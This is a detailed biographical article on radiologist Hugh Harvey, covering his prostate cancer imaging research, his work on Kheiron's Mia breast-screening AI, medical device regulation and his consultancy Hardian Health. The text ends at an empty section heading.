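# Hugh Harvey: radiologist, medical AI clinical director and founder of Hardian Health

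## Who is Hugh Harvey, and what medical and research training came first?

Hugh Harvey is a British doctor and former consultant radiologist who runs Hardian Health, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through regulation. Before that, he worked at the AI companies Babylon Health and Kheiron Medical Technologies. He is best known for arguing that large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt, are medical devices once someone offers them for clinical work, and that they have to meet the same rules as any other medical device. A medical device is any product, including software, that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.

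### From Imperial to radiology

Most of the detail about Harvey's early years comes from Harvey himself. In *Hugh Harvey*, a profile he wrote for I'm a Scientist, a website where school pupils question researchers, he writes that he attended Imperial College London from 2000 to 2006. He left with a medical degree and a science degree. Years later he described his later training to Shubhanan Upadhyay, a friend from medical school who hosts the podcast *Global Perspectives on Digital Health*. He spent his foundation years, the two years of supervised hospital work that follow a British medical degree, on the south coast, then completed specialist training in radiology in 2014. The I'm a Scientist profile lists hospital jobs in London, Chichester and Brighton, which fits this account.

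A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical scans. The radiologist looks for disease in a set of images, sometimes hundreds of them, and writes a report on where it is, how far it extends and how dangerous it looks. Another doctor then uses that report to treat the patient. In *Teaching pigeons to spot gorillas* (2016), an essay for the Institute of Cancer Research (ICR) in London, Harvey complained that patients tend to confuse radiologists with radiographers, who take the pictures, or to assume that their own doctor reads the images. He also wrote that the average cancer patient has six scans over the course of the disease, and that the UK had fewer radiologists than there were tigers in the wild.

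Hardian Health's *Meet Our Experienced Multidisciplinary Team* lists Harvey's qualifications as MBBS BSc(Hons) FRCR MD(Res) FBIR. The first two are his Imperial degrees. FRCR is Fellow of the Royal College of Radiologists, a title that British radiologists earn by passing the college's examinations during specialist training. MD(Res) is a research doctorate that qualified doctors earn by writing a thesis, unlike the American MD, which is the basic medical degree. FBIR is Fellow of the British Institute of Radiology, a professional society that publishes a journal in which Harvey's research appeared.

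### Research on prostate cancer

After qualifying as a specialist, Harvey spent about two years at the ICR as a clinical research fellow. The job combined research and hospital medicine, and he described a week of experiments on Monday and Tuesday, patients' scans on Wednesday and Thursday, and writing up on Friday. He told pupils that the big question was whether doctors could find cancer earlier than they already did.

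His subject was the prostate, where the existing tests for cancer were poor. *Re-inventing the finger* (Harvey, 2015) described them for a lay reader. A doctor can feel for hard tissue with a fingertip, but the result depends heavily on the doctor. The standard blood test is unreliable. A biopsy that took 10 to 12 samples from random sites had, by Harvey's figure, a less than even chance of hitting a cancer. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) did much better but cost £400 to £800 a scan, which he thought too expensive for screening every man. *The role of imaging in the diagnosis of primary prostate cancer*, a review he wrote with the ICR radiologist Nandita deSouza, put MRI's sensitivity below 75% and its specificity above 90%, meaning that it missed more than a quarter of cancers but seldom raised a false alarm.

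This MRI combines several kinds of scan. T2-weighted images show anatomy. Diffusion-weighted images measure how freely water moves, and it moves less in the packed cells of a tumour. Dynamic contrast-enhanced images follow an injected dye to show the extra blood vessels that tumours grow. Harvey wrote in a 2016 essay that this appeals to researchers because they can treat the scan as a table of numbers and look for clusters where water movement is low and blood flow is high, without looking at a picture.

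Harvey, Orton and colleagues took up a more practical problem in the main paper from this period, *Volumetry of the dominant intraprostatic tumour lesion* (2017). They asked which kind of scan radiotherapy planners should use to outline the largest tumour in the prostate, which is sometimes given an extra dose. If the outline is too large, the dose can injure the rectum, and if it is too small, the treatment works less well in the long run.

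The team used existing scans from 41 men and later excluded one because of faulty data. Two readers, one with 4 years' experience of prostate MRI and the other with 20, outlined the main tumour slice by slice with a mouse. They left at least a week between scan types so that they would not remember their earlier outlines. Multiplying the outlined areas by the slice thickness gave the tumour volume. Twenty of the men later had their prostates removed. A pathologist marked out the actual tumour on 4 mm sections of each prostate, and the team measured it by counting millimetre squares on a grid.

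| Scan type | What it shows | Mean tumour volume in 40 men (reader 1 / reader 2) | Mean difference from the removed tumour in 20 men (reader 1 / reader 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T2-weighted | Anatomy | 2.40 / 2.29 cm³ | +33% / +16% |
| Diffusion-weighted | Water movement | 1.77 / 1.62 cm³ | +3% / −26% |
| Dynamic contrast-enhanced | Blood supply | 1.01 / 0.90 cm³ | −32% / −79% |

Harvey and colleagues recommended the T2-weighted images. Volumes drawn on them correlated most closely with the real volumes (0.97 and 0.93), though they were too large. Part of the excess is probably an artefact, since a removed prostate shrinks in preservative. The dye images were the least reliable and missed much of the tumour.

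The two readers agreed less closely than the published abstract suggests. It describes the volumes as reproducible to within 1 cm³ on every scan type, but on diffusion-weighted images the limits of agreement, the range that should hold about 95% of the differences between readers, ran from 1.3 cm³ in one direction to 1.7 cm³ in the other. Even a difference of 1 cm³ is large when the average tumour measures about 2.4 cm³. The team argued that planners add a wide margin around any outline, so the two readers' drawings should lead to much the same treatment.

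They also tested whether the scans could reveal how aggressive a tumour was. For each man, they calculated what share of the T2-weighted volume showed up on each of the other two scan types. They found no difference in these shares across Gleason grades, the pathologist's scale of how abnormal prostate cancer looks. Only 8 men were in the lowest grade group and 11 in the highest, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result also doesn't rule out the idea in the 2016 essay, which was about how low the water movement is inside a tumour, not how much of the tumour shows it.

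Harvey told Upadhyay that he had also used "a bit of machine learning" in these years to segment MRI scans, which means marking which parts of an image belong to a given structure, such as an organ or a tumour. Usually, people outline the structure on many scans, and a program adjusts itself until its outlines match theirs. It can then outline scans that nobody has marked. Harvey mentioned this work only briefly and didn't say which structures the software outlined or how accurately. The outlining in the 2017 paper was all done by hand, and the paper mentioned automatic outlining of tumours only as a future possibility. It seems safest to treat the machine learning as a sideline. Other researchers at the ICR have since trained a system on more than 500 whole-body diffusion scans, without outlines drawn by experts, and it marked out the skeleton, internal organs and spinal canal in minutes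 with near-human performance.

Harvey's research also involved ultrasound. Shear wave elastography sends low-frequency vibrations through tissue to measure its stiffness, which a doctor can judge roughly with a finger. In 2015 Harvey wrote that an ICR trial called PROFILE would compare the technique with MRI in the same men, and he hoped it might one day be used for screening. *Ultrasound Shear Wave Elastography of the Normal Prostate* (2018) reports such a comparison in 20 men. Two newly trained operators each scanned 10 of them, and their agreement was fair to good, with a coefficient of 0.67 for the whole gland, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.81 after correcting for one operator's consistently higher readings. Stiffness correlated only weakly with the MRI measurements in the outer part of the gland and not at all in the inner part. Because the study looked at normal tissue, it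 does not show whether the technique could rule out cancer, as screening would require.

Harvey's MD thesis was titled *Morphological and functional imaging of prostate cancer and its microenvironment* (2017). Morphological imaging shows the shape of the tissue, and functional imaging shows how water and blood move through it.

### Two prizes for science writing

Both of Harvey's ICR essays won the institute's prize for writing about cancer science for a general audience. The prize is named after Mel Greaves, an eminent ICR scientist. "Re-inventing the finger" won in 2015, and the essay on pigeons and gorillas was a joint winner in 2016. Short biographies such as HDR UK's *Dr Hugh Harvey* reasonably count these as two ICR Science Writer of the Year awards.

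The 2016 essay is also an early statement of Harvey's views on AI. He made fun of Silicon Valley's predictions and reported that the guess from Microsoft's image-captioning program, when given a brain scan, was a man on a skateboard. He argued that a program that answers "cancer" or "no cancer" does much less than a radiologist, who describes where the tumour is, what it has invaded and what else is on the scan. Still, he expected computers to make the first pass over scans in the "not-too-distant future", clearing the normal ones and leaving the suspicious ones to people. He thought this could go a long way towards solving the shortage of radiologists.

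### The consultant post

Harvey left the ICR, spent a year at Babylon Health and then became a consultant, the senior grade of hospital doctor in Britain. *Hugh Harvey*, a speaker-style biography from the King's Fund, a health policy charity, describes the post as academic radiology at King's College London, with research interests in AI for medical imaging. Harvey told Upadhyay that he was a consultant "only for three months" before joining Kheiron. The King's Fund biography still lists the job as current, but it is out of date, since Hardian Health calls Harvey, its managing director, an "ex-consultant radiologist". Almost all of Harvey's years of hospital practice were therefore as a trainee and research fellow.

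### When software becomes a medical device

Nearly all of Harvey's work since has involved getting software through regulatory review. He told Upadhyay that medical regulation depends on the ratio of benefit to risk. An X-ray helps a doctor find disease but slightly raises the patient's lifetime risk of cancer. Software can leak patients' data or give a wrong answer that leads to a wrong decision about care. The maker has to measure both benefit and risk and show that the benefit is larger.

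Harvey likes the saying that regulations are "written in blood", and gives thalidomide as the reason the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exists. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took it in pregnancy. The FDA is decades older than the drug, but the scandal did push Congress to tighten American drug law in 1962.

The rules for software start from its intended purpose, which is the maker's statement of what the product does, for whom and in what setting. A program that lets patients look at their own X-rays at home is not a medical device, because it only stores and displays pictures. If the maker sells the same program to radiologists for diagnosing disease, it becomes one, even if the code is the same. A program that marks a suspected tumour on a scan is clearly a device, because it is meant to help with a diagnosis. Such a product is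 usually called software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that is a device in its own right and not part of a physical machine such as a scanner.

In the EU, the maker's advertising and sales claims count towards the intended purpose, along with the label and instructions. A company that promotes its app as a way to find cancer therefore cannot avoid the rules with a disclaimer in small print.

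The next step is to determine the product's risk class, which sets how much evidence and outside review it needs. The EU has four classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). Under its current rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally starts at IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The tumour-marking program would be at least IIa, and there is a good case for a higher class because a missed cancer can be fatal.

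For most class I products, the maker checks its own work and applies the CE mark to declare that the product meets EU requirements. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised to audit and certify medical devices. This body inspects the company's quality system and its technical and clinical evidence. A hospital can therefore learn rather little from a CE mark without knowing the product's class.

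Great Britain has its own version, the UKCA mark, and calls its certifiers approved bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees them and enforces the rules on the market, but does not normally certify devices itself. In the United States, the FDA sorts devices into three classes and itself decides whether the riskier ones can be sold.

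## What did Harvey do at Babylon Health and Kheiron Medical Technologies?

Harvey spent the year after leaving the ICR at Babylon Health, a British company whose app let patients describe their symptoms to an AI chatbot and consult doctors remotely. According to the King's Fund biography, he worked in clinical AI and predictive analytics. In *The Story of Radiology AI*, a note on Hardian's website, Harvey describes his job as lead for regulatory affairs. The two descriptions are compatible, since The Computational Medicine Podcast lists his title as lead for regulatory affairs in clinical AI.

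According to a speaker biography from Imperial College London, Babylon's AI team developed models for triage, diagnosis and prediction from 2016. Someone in charge of regulatory affairs would normally work out which of these counted as medical devices and what evidence each one needed. The chatbot was awkward to assess, and *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, from IE CGC, a governance research centre at Spain's IE University, called it a test case for how regulators appraise such products. But Harvey's published biographies give only his job titles, so it isn't clear which products he handled or what he sent to regulators.

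Harvey most likely worked at Babylon from 2016 to 2017 and at Kheiron Medical Technologies from mid-2017 to late 2019. These dates are inferred, because on the podcast Global Perspectives on Digital Health he gave only durations, including two and a half years as Kheiron's clinical director. *High-Resolution Mammogram Synthesis using Progressive Generative Adversarial Networks*, a July 2018 paper by Korkinof, Rijken and colleagues, lists Kheiron as his employer, and the Hardian note, dated 1 January 2020, describes the Kheiron job as past. Two of the short biographies put the consultant post earlier, one before Babylon and the other before the ICR, but the King's Fund gives the same order as Harvey did on the podcast.

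### Mia and double reading

Kheiron was a London start-up that made software to read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. It launched the software in 2019 as Mia, short for mammography intelligent assessment.

In the UK and most of Europe, two people read every screening mammogram. Each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, another reader or a panel decides, which is called arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which double reading raised cancer detection by 6% to 15%. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screens, the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found 82 more, but recalled another 612 women to find them.

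Mia takes the second reader's place. NHS England's *Mia mammography intelligent assessment* explains that a person and the software each read the scan. If they disagree, a second person decides, so Mia can't overrule a radiologist. Mia isn't given the first reader's opinion. Human second readers sometimes see it, and at all the sites in the Sharma study they could choose to.

The software is a convolutional neural network, a kind of deep learning program that passes an image through many layers of small filters. Early layers pick up simple features such as edges, and later layers combine them into larger patterns. The program learns the filters during training, and Kheiron trained Mia on more than 3 million images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3, which takes a woman's mammograms,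 normally two views of each breast, and produces a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above a set threshold, Mia recommends recall and outlines up to three suspicious areas. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

### The 2018 CE mark

The software received its CE mark in 2018. According to MedImaging International's *Breast Cancer Screening Machine Learning Software Receives CE Mark* (2018), European hospitals could now use it as a second reader in breast screening, where it would suggest whether to recall each patient and show the location of any suspicious lesion. They could also use it to sort unread scans so that radiologists saw the most worrying ones first.

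The EU's Medical Devices Directive still applied, since the stricter regulation that replaced it took effect only in 2021. The directive required a maker to evaluate the clinical evidence and show that its device was safe and worked as claimed. Neither MedImaging International nor Medical Device Network reported the software's risk class, so it isn't clear whether a notified body checked this work.

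The evidence was an independent study at several centres. MedImaging International reported "indications of performance above the average national benchmarks" for screening radiologists, and Medical Device Network reported better accuracy than a single radiologist. Neither said how many women were studied, what share of cancers Mia found or how many false alarms it raised. The comparison is also a problem because Kheiron was offering to replace one radiologist in a pair. The result that matters is how a radiologist and Mia together compare with two radiologists.

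During the Covid pandemic, Kheiron published such a comparison in a press release, *New results show Mia, Kheiron's breast screening AI*, about an internal study of 40,588 mammograms from three NHS centres. A radiologist with Mia found 8.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and two radiologists found 8.5. The recall rate was 4% to 5% either way. Kheiron also said that Mia cut the second reader's time by 81.9%, but this was the share of cases where Mia and the human reader agreed. Equating the two assumes that a disputed scan takes no more work than an ordinary one, although arbitration usually takes longer.

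Harvey was probably clinical director when the mark came through, but he has said little about his part in getting it. The company's chief medical officer, Christopher Austin, spoke for it in news reports. A clinical director at a firm like this generally supplies the medical judgement that its engineers lack. Part of the job is helping to define the product's intended purpose. Calling Mia a second reader, with a person settling disagreements, is a much easier claim to support than saying it can screen women alone. The clinical director also helps to design the studies, for instance by deciding how long to follow women whose scans looked normal. If the follow-up is too short, cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will count as correct results. Someone then has to judge whether the findings support what the company wants to say in its regulatory file and its advertising.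 Harvey probably did some of this at Kheiron, but how much is unknown.

### Was Kheiron first?

Harvey told Upadhyay that Kheiron got "Europe's first CE mark for a deep learning based device", then mentioned breast cancer and mammograms. He could have meant the first for any deep learning device, or only the first for one that detects breast cancer. The podcast's written summary uses the second meaning. NHS England says only that Mia was the first product from a UK company to receive the CE mark for deep learning software in radiology. Harvey also wrote "first UK company" in his Hardian note.

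The FDA cleared deep learning software for heart MRI from the Californian company Arterys in January 2017, well over a year before Kheiron's CE mark. That makes the broadest version of Harvey's claim doubtful, although an American clearance can't disprove a European first. The breast cancer version is harder to check because the EU had no public register of CE-marked devices in 2018. The UK wording is the safest to repeat, although NHS England may well have taken it from Kheiron.

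### What later studies found

The main published studies of Mia came out after Harvey had left, and he isn't an author of any of them. Sharma and colleagues reran old screening decisions with Mia as the second reader. They registered the study in March 2019, when Harvey was probably still at Kheiron. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) covers the software's introduction at a Hungarian screening provider. De Vries and colleagues evaluated Mia at NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland, in a study called GEMINI.

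| Study | Screening covered | What Mia did | Cancers found per 1,000 | Human reading work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues | 275,900 screens, UK and Hungary, 2009–2019 | Replaced the second reader (simulated) | UK: 8.6, against 8.8 with two people; Hungary: 7.6, against 7.7 | Down 30.0% to 44.8% |
| Ng and colleagues | Pilots in 2021, then 15,953 live screens to January 2023, Hungary | Rechecked scans that two people had cleared (live) | 0.7 extra in routine use | Up 4% to 6% across the phases |
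| De Vries and colleagues | 10,889 women, Grampian, 2023 | Rechecked cleared scans (live) and replaced some second reads (simulated) | 1.0 extra | Down by up to 31% |

Sharma's team tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines. Many of the authors worked for Kheiron, but an outside research company carried out the planned statistical analysis. To pass, Mia and a radiologist had to do no more than 10% worse, in relative terms, than two radiologists. They passed on every measure at every site, though in the UK they caught slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists did (83.9% against 86.1%).

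The simulation put Mia at some disadvantage, though. If Mia flagged a scan that both human readers had cleared, there was no past arbitration decision to use, so the researchers kept the humans' answer. This mattered most for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Mia flagged 111 of the study's 373 interval cancers, compared with 26 for the first human reader, but only 27 of Mia's 111 counted as detected in the simulated double reading.

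Mia also raised many more false alarms than people did. At the UK sites it flagged 10% to 11% of the scans from women confirmed not to have cancer, while the first human reader flagged 3% to 5%. Across the whole study, the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The estimated savings in the table account for the extra arbitration, and the lower figure is based on an arbitration taking four times as long as an ordinary read.

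In Hungary, the clinics used Mia as a safety net. Two radiologists read every scan as usual, and if Mia flagged one they had cleared, a senior radiologist looked again. In the first seven months of routine use, Mia flagged 1,186 scans. The radiologists recalled 48 of the women and found 11 cancers. This was half as many extra cancers per screen as in the extended pilot, which found 13 in 9,112 screens. The clinics had raised Mia's threshold after the pilot to limit the extra reading, but this probably explains little of the drop, since an even stricter threshold would have kept 11 of the pilot's 13 cancers. The drop may be partly because one radiologist reviewed each flagged scan in routine use, compared with three in the pilot. It could also be chance, since the numbers are small.

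GEMINI tested 17 ways of using the software, most of them in simulation. The live part was a safety net like the Hungarian one. Routine reading found 106 cancers. Mia then flagged 1,345 scans that the readers had cleared, and senior readers recalled 55 of those women and found 11 more cancers. Most of these extra reviews took less than 30 seconds. The 31% saving in work comes from the simulated part, in which Mia replaced the second reader when neither it nor the first reader recommended recall. That figure assumes that one person reviews each scan the safety net flags. With three people, as in some of GEMINI's own reviews, it drops to 19%.

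A software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and Mia did not process another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. The benefit would therefore look smaller if everyone who attends screening were counted. The researchers don't yet have three years of follow-up, so they can't say how many cancers both Mia and the readers missed.

Mia is also sensitive to changes in the scanners. *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service*, a report of an expert roundtable, describes an earlier test on more than 80,000 sets of mammograms from Grampian, in which Mia's performance shifted when software affecting the images changed. The GEMINI team dealt with this by pausing changes to the mammography machines during the study, which a screening service can't do forever. These studies support using Mia as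 a safety net more strongly than using it to replace the second reader, because only the safety net has been used live.

Kheiron stopped being an independent company in 2024, when DeepHealth, an American medical imaging software business, bought it (Axente, 2024). As of March 2026, DeepHealth still belonged to RadNet, a large US provider of scans (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

### Papers on imaging AI, 2017 to 2020

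While at Kheiron, Harvey wrote about why any company training such software struggles to get usable data. Hospitals hold huge numbers of scans, but very few are ready to use. Some lack reliable labels, and others lack the consent or security arrangements needed to share them with a developer. *A Standardised Approach for Preparing Imaging Data for Machine Learning Tasks* (Harvey and Glocker, 2019) proposed a medical imaging data readiness scale, MIDaR, and recommended that hospitals and developers use it to agree on the state of a dataset before starting a project. Harvey had set out an earlier version in a 2017 AuntMinnieEurope column, *Is medical imaging data ready for artificial intelligence?*, adapting a general scale by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence.

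Harvey was also sixth of ten authors on *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* (2020). In it, Willemink and colleagues warned that most developers train on small samples from small geographic areas, and that the resulting programs often work poorly elsewhere. They called for large, representative datasets with expert labels and described how to prepare them.

In their 2018 paper, Korkinof and colleagues generated artificial images as a way round a shortage of real ones. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Training began at low resolution and added detail in stages, which made it more stable. The resulting images measured 1280 by 1024 pixels, a record for synthetic medical images at the time. They suggested using such images to enlarge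 training sets, or to help software recognise scans unlike those it was trained on.

Two other publications made the case for products like Mia. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Screening* (Harvey, Khara and colleagues, 2019) blamed the failure of older detection software on its hand-coded features, which produced too many false alarms. Harvey and his colleagues expected deep learning, with expert oversight, to allow screening with one human reader. *The Role of Deep Learning in Breast Screening* (Harvey, Karpati and colleagues, 2019) recommended the technology as an answer to the shortage of radiologists and said it was "close to surpassing human performance". All eight of its authors worked for Kheiron. Later results were more mixed. In the Sharma study, Mia did better than the first human reader in Hungary, but in the UK it found about the same share of cancers with more false alarms.

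Harvey then joined a large international group that wrote reporting rules for clinical trials of AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. The group began with 29 candidate items, surveyed 103 people about them and settled the list at a two-day meeting. Researchers should now describe the skills users need, where the AI fits into care, and how they handled its inputs and outputs. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) did the same for trial plans, which researchers write before a trial begins.

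Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that only 3 of the 52 journals in their review explicitly endorsed or required the new checklist. The recent trials they reviewed still reported most of its items, but covered some of the AI-specific ones poorly.

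## What does Hardian Health do, and what public roles and views has Harvey taken on?

Harvey set up Hardian Health after leaving Kheiron, most likely in late 2019, though he hasn't given a year in his published interviews and profiles. Hardian's first clients mostly made radiology software. Harvey told *Global Perspectives on Digital Health* that by 2025 the company was also working on mental health, heart, lung and pathology products and "a couple of large language models".

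Hardian Health's staff list gives a good idea of what it sells. The largest group works on regulation and quality. They help manufacturers define a product's intended purpose and risk class, then build a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product and for vetting suppliers. Most large regulators accept ISO 13485, an international standard for these systems. Clinical staff plan studies and assemble the evidence that the product is safe and works. Health economists estimate whether the product is worth its price, and other advisers help companies sell to the NHS.

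The firm also has a patent attorney, because regulatory and patent claims can conflict. Many devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Harvey warned on the podcast that a company that has told the FDA its product is the same as someone else's may later struggle to persuade a court that it invented something new. A rival's lawyers can still quote the FDA filing, although it doesn't settle the matter because patent law applies a different test.

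### Taking MEMORI through certification

One of Hardian's clients is Sanome, a British company that makes software called MEMORI. According to *Sanome's AI tool gains certification for early detection of hospital infections* (Day, 2025), MEMORI analyses vital signs and clinicians' notes from electronic patient records and predicts hospital-acquired infections up to 72 hours before they appear. Sanome aims it at neurological patients, who are especially vulnerable to these infections.

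MEMORI is a class IIb device because a missed infection in intensive care could seriously harm a patient. Sanome therefore needed a certificate from a notified body.

Hardian Health's case study *Sanome* describes the consultancy's part in this. Its regulatory team advised on what evidence the EU's device regulation required and helped plan the submission. Its clinical team looked for weaknesses in Sanome's clinical and technical evidence before the notified body could find them. Nita Shah, who leads quality and regulation at Sanome, said this "made a critical difference". The case study gives no accuracy figures for MEMORI and doesn't describe the studies behind it.

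The notified body's review alone takes a long time. In Hardian Health's *From AI regulation to NHS adoption* (2026), Harvey describes how one such body, Kiwa, audits a company in two stages, reviews its technical documents and follows up on any shortcomings. On the podcast, he said that audits cost £50,000 to £100,000 and that companies can wait up to a year for one. He had seen companies with decent budgets finish the whole process in 12 to 18 months.

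Sanome had its certificate by August 2025. Hardian and Day also say that the MHRA approved MEMORI, but Sanome probably only registered it with the agency, since Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices.

Hardian has also made two different claims about what MEMORI was first to do. In a headline on its blog, *Insights*, it called MEMORI the UK's first certified AI tool for tackling hospital-acquired infections. In its case study, it claims only that MEMORI was the first UK-built certified software to predict them in neurological patients in real time, which is much safer to repeat. The Royal Hospital for Neuro-disability and East Kent Hospitals have since begun adding MEMORI to their records systems, according to Hospital Management's *Sanome to roll out AI infection detection tool in two UK hospitals*. Its use there will be a better test of whether its warnings prevent harm.

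### Three tallies of devices

Harvey's profiles give different totals for this kind of work. HDR UK credits him with helping to CE mark "over 30" medical devices. His BMJ Future Health profile, which the Hamlyn Symposium also used, says he helped bring "dozens" of software devices to market, which covers only software but in any country. On the podcast in 2025, he said of the compliance process, "Done it 150 times now". That total could include projects that never reached the market, and could count a product more than once if it was reviewed in both Europe and America or needed a new certificate.

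The three totals are consistent with each other, but the last one does not show that 150 devices were approved. All three probably come from Harvey, and they count products he helped with, usually as part of a team. The makers hold the certificates.

### The summit, HaRi and the value of radiology AI

Hardian held its largest conference so far on 29 April 2026 at BMA House in London. Speakers came from the MHRA, three notified bodies and NICE, which advises the NHS on whether treatments and technologies are worth paying for. Harvey wrote that a common theme among the regulators was a move from a single check before sale towards monitoring throughout a product's life. Researchers from the University of Birmingham warned that the current system for reporting harm is slow and may miss cases.

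Krishna Juluru, formerly of the FDA, discussed a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai that the agency had rejected. Harvey concluded that the FDA, in its decisions, still does not accept monitoring after sale as a substitute for review before sale, even though American policy is leaning the other way. Hardian's staff ran workshops on health economics, NHS procurement and management systems, all areas in which the company sells advice.

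Its database, HaRi (Hardian Regulatory Intelligence), grew out of a problem that hospitals face when they buy devices. The MHRA's public register gives a manufacturer's name and the risk class of its device, but not the device's name. If a company has registered several products, a buyer can't tell which is which or what any of them is for. Hardian Health's *Creating a global regulatory intelligence database* compared the registers of the UK, EU, US, Canada and Australia and placed the MHRA's last, with "nil points". The FDA releases the most information, often including a product's intended purpose and test results, but spreads it over 27 databases. The EU's register had a field for intended purpose that manufacturers seldom filled in.

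HaRi searches all five regulators' records at once. It offers basic searches free and charges for extras such as safety alerts, according to Hardian Health's *Global regulatory intelligence at your fingertips*. It can't supply information that a regulator withholds, so the British entries will stay thin unless manufacturers fill in the gaps. CERSI-AI, a publicly funded research centre for the regulation of medical AI, funded the product. Hardian also names the MHRA as a backer, although the launch article mocked the agency's register.

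Hardian has also looked at whether radiology AI is worth buying. In its *Insights*, it announces a systematic review in the journal *European Radiology*, written with Professor Zanca of the European Commission, as a step towards guidance on how to measure this. The usual measure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost of a new method divided by the extra health it produces. If software added £50 to the cost of each patient's care and an average of 0.005 years to each patient's healthy life, the ratio would be £10,000 per healthy year.

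Those two numbers are hard to get. The studies of Mia, for example, contain much less information on how long or how well the women lived than on reading time and cancers found. Hardian's economists told the summit that companies often struggle to collect such data, and advised them to start early.

### Committees, boards and the National Commission

Harvey is managing director of Hardian. His King's Fund biography lists him as a member of the Royal College of Radiologists' Radiology Informatics Committee, but it gives no dates and is out of date, so he may no longer be on the committee. HDR UK says that he has "held board positions at several startups", without naming the companies or giving dates. The wording suggests that at least some of these positions have ended.

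Harvey may be linked to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to recommend new rules. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* names 12 core members, and he isn't one of them. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a March list of the working groups that supported the Commission, shows that Hardian had a representative in the Technology Working Group, alongside Google, Anthropic, Microsoft AI and others with commercial interests. The list names only organisations, so the representative could have been Harvey or a colleague.

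Hardian and the Commission had other ties. The Commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, is executive director of CERSI-AI, which funded HaRi, and Hardian's website quotes him calling the database "an exceptional resource". Neil Lawrence, who led the Technology Working Group, devised the data readiness scale that Harvey adapted for medical imaging in 2017. These ties don't show that Harvey shaped the recommendations.

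### Advice for companies and regulators

Harvey likes to compare regulatory approval to a driving test, since lessons cost money but nobody expects to drive without them. On the podcast he told founders to spend 5% to 10% of their budget on compliance and to start on day one, because neglected problems pile up into what he calls "regulatory debt". He often sees start-ups raise £1 million to £5 million and set aside about £10,000 for compliance, which is 1% at most. By his own figures, though, even 10% could be too little for the smallest companies, because the audits alone could use up £100,000 of a £1 million budget.

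He has also written about the "five stages of regulatory grief". Founders begin in denial, get angry when they're told about the rules, look for the cheapest way round them and despair at the paperwork. Eventually they accept it and are proud of the result. The piece is funny, but it is also a sales pitch, since most founders will pay for help before they reach acceptance.

Harvey also thinks many companies aim too low. The 510(k) route is quick, but it limits a new product to doing much the same thing as an existing one. He would like more companies to follow Skin Analytics, whose software has class III certification to do a task without a person checking each result. He said class III was "not actually that much harder" than class II, though his view may reflect the experience of 150 rounds of the process.

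Ankeet Tanna, a senior clinical consultant at Hardian, makes a related argument in a post on the company's blog, where he calls relying on clinicians to verify AI output a short-sighted solution.

Harvey wants every manufacturer to have to post its product's intended purpose online, including who it suits and when it shouldn't be used, much like the leaflet in a packet of pills. He also wants regulators to publish anonymised versions of the advice they give companies about novel products. He currently hears this advice on private calls and can use it for later clients, but he can't make it public.

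Harvey also wants governments to fund regulators properly, as he blames much of the delay in Europe and Britain on a shortage of reviewers. The British government has accepted in principle a recommendation of long-term funding for the MHRA, according to the health technology news site HTN. This would help the agency but do less to shorten the queues at notified bodies, which are mostly private organisations funded by manufacturers' fees.

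The National Commission's proposals partly matched what Harvey had asked for. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones: the public should be able to look up an AI device's safety record, including any incidents; the MHRA should get stronger enforcement powers; and makers should monitor their products for as long as they are in use. HTN reported that the Commission also called for "predictable mechanisms" for companies to talk to regulators early. That would make advice easier to get, but it isn't the same as publishing the advice.

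The Commission also compared new AI models to learner drivers. It wants the MHRA to let them into the NHS on "L-plates", under close supervision, and to grant fuller authorisation once they have performed well there. In Harvey's version of the analogy, the company passes its test before driving on the road.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, and the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out priorities and first steps. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate medical AI. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on monitoring products after sale. Acceptance doesn't change the law by itself. The government's statement, quoted in Bone's *Government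 accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (2026), commits the UK only "to developing" a new approach.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

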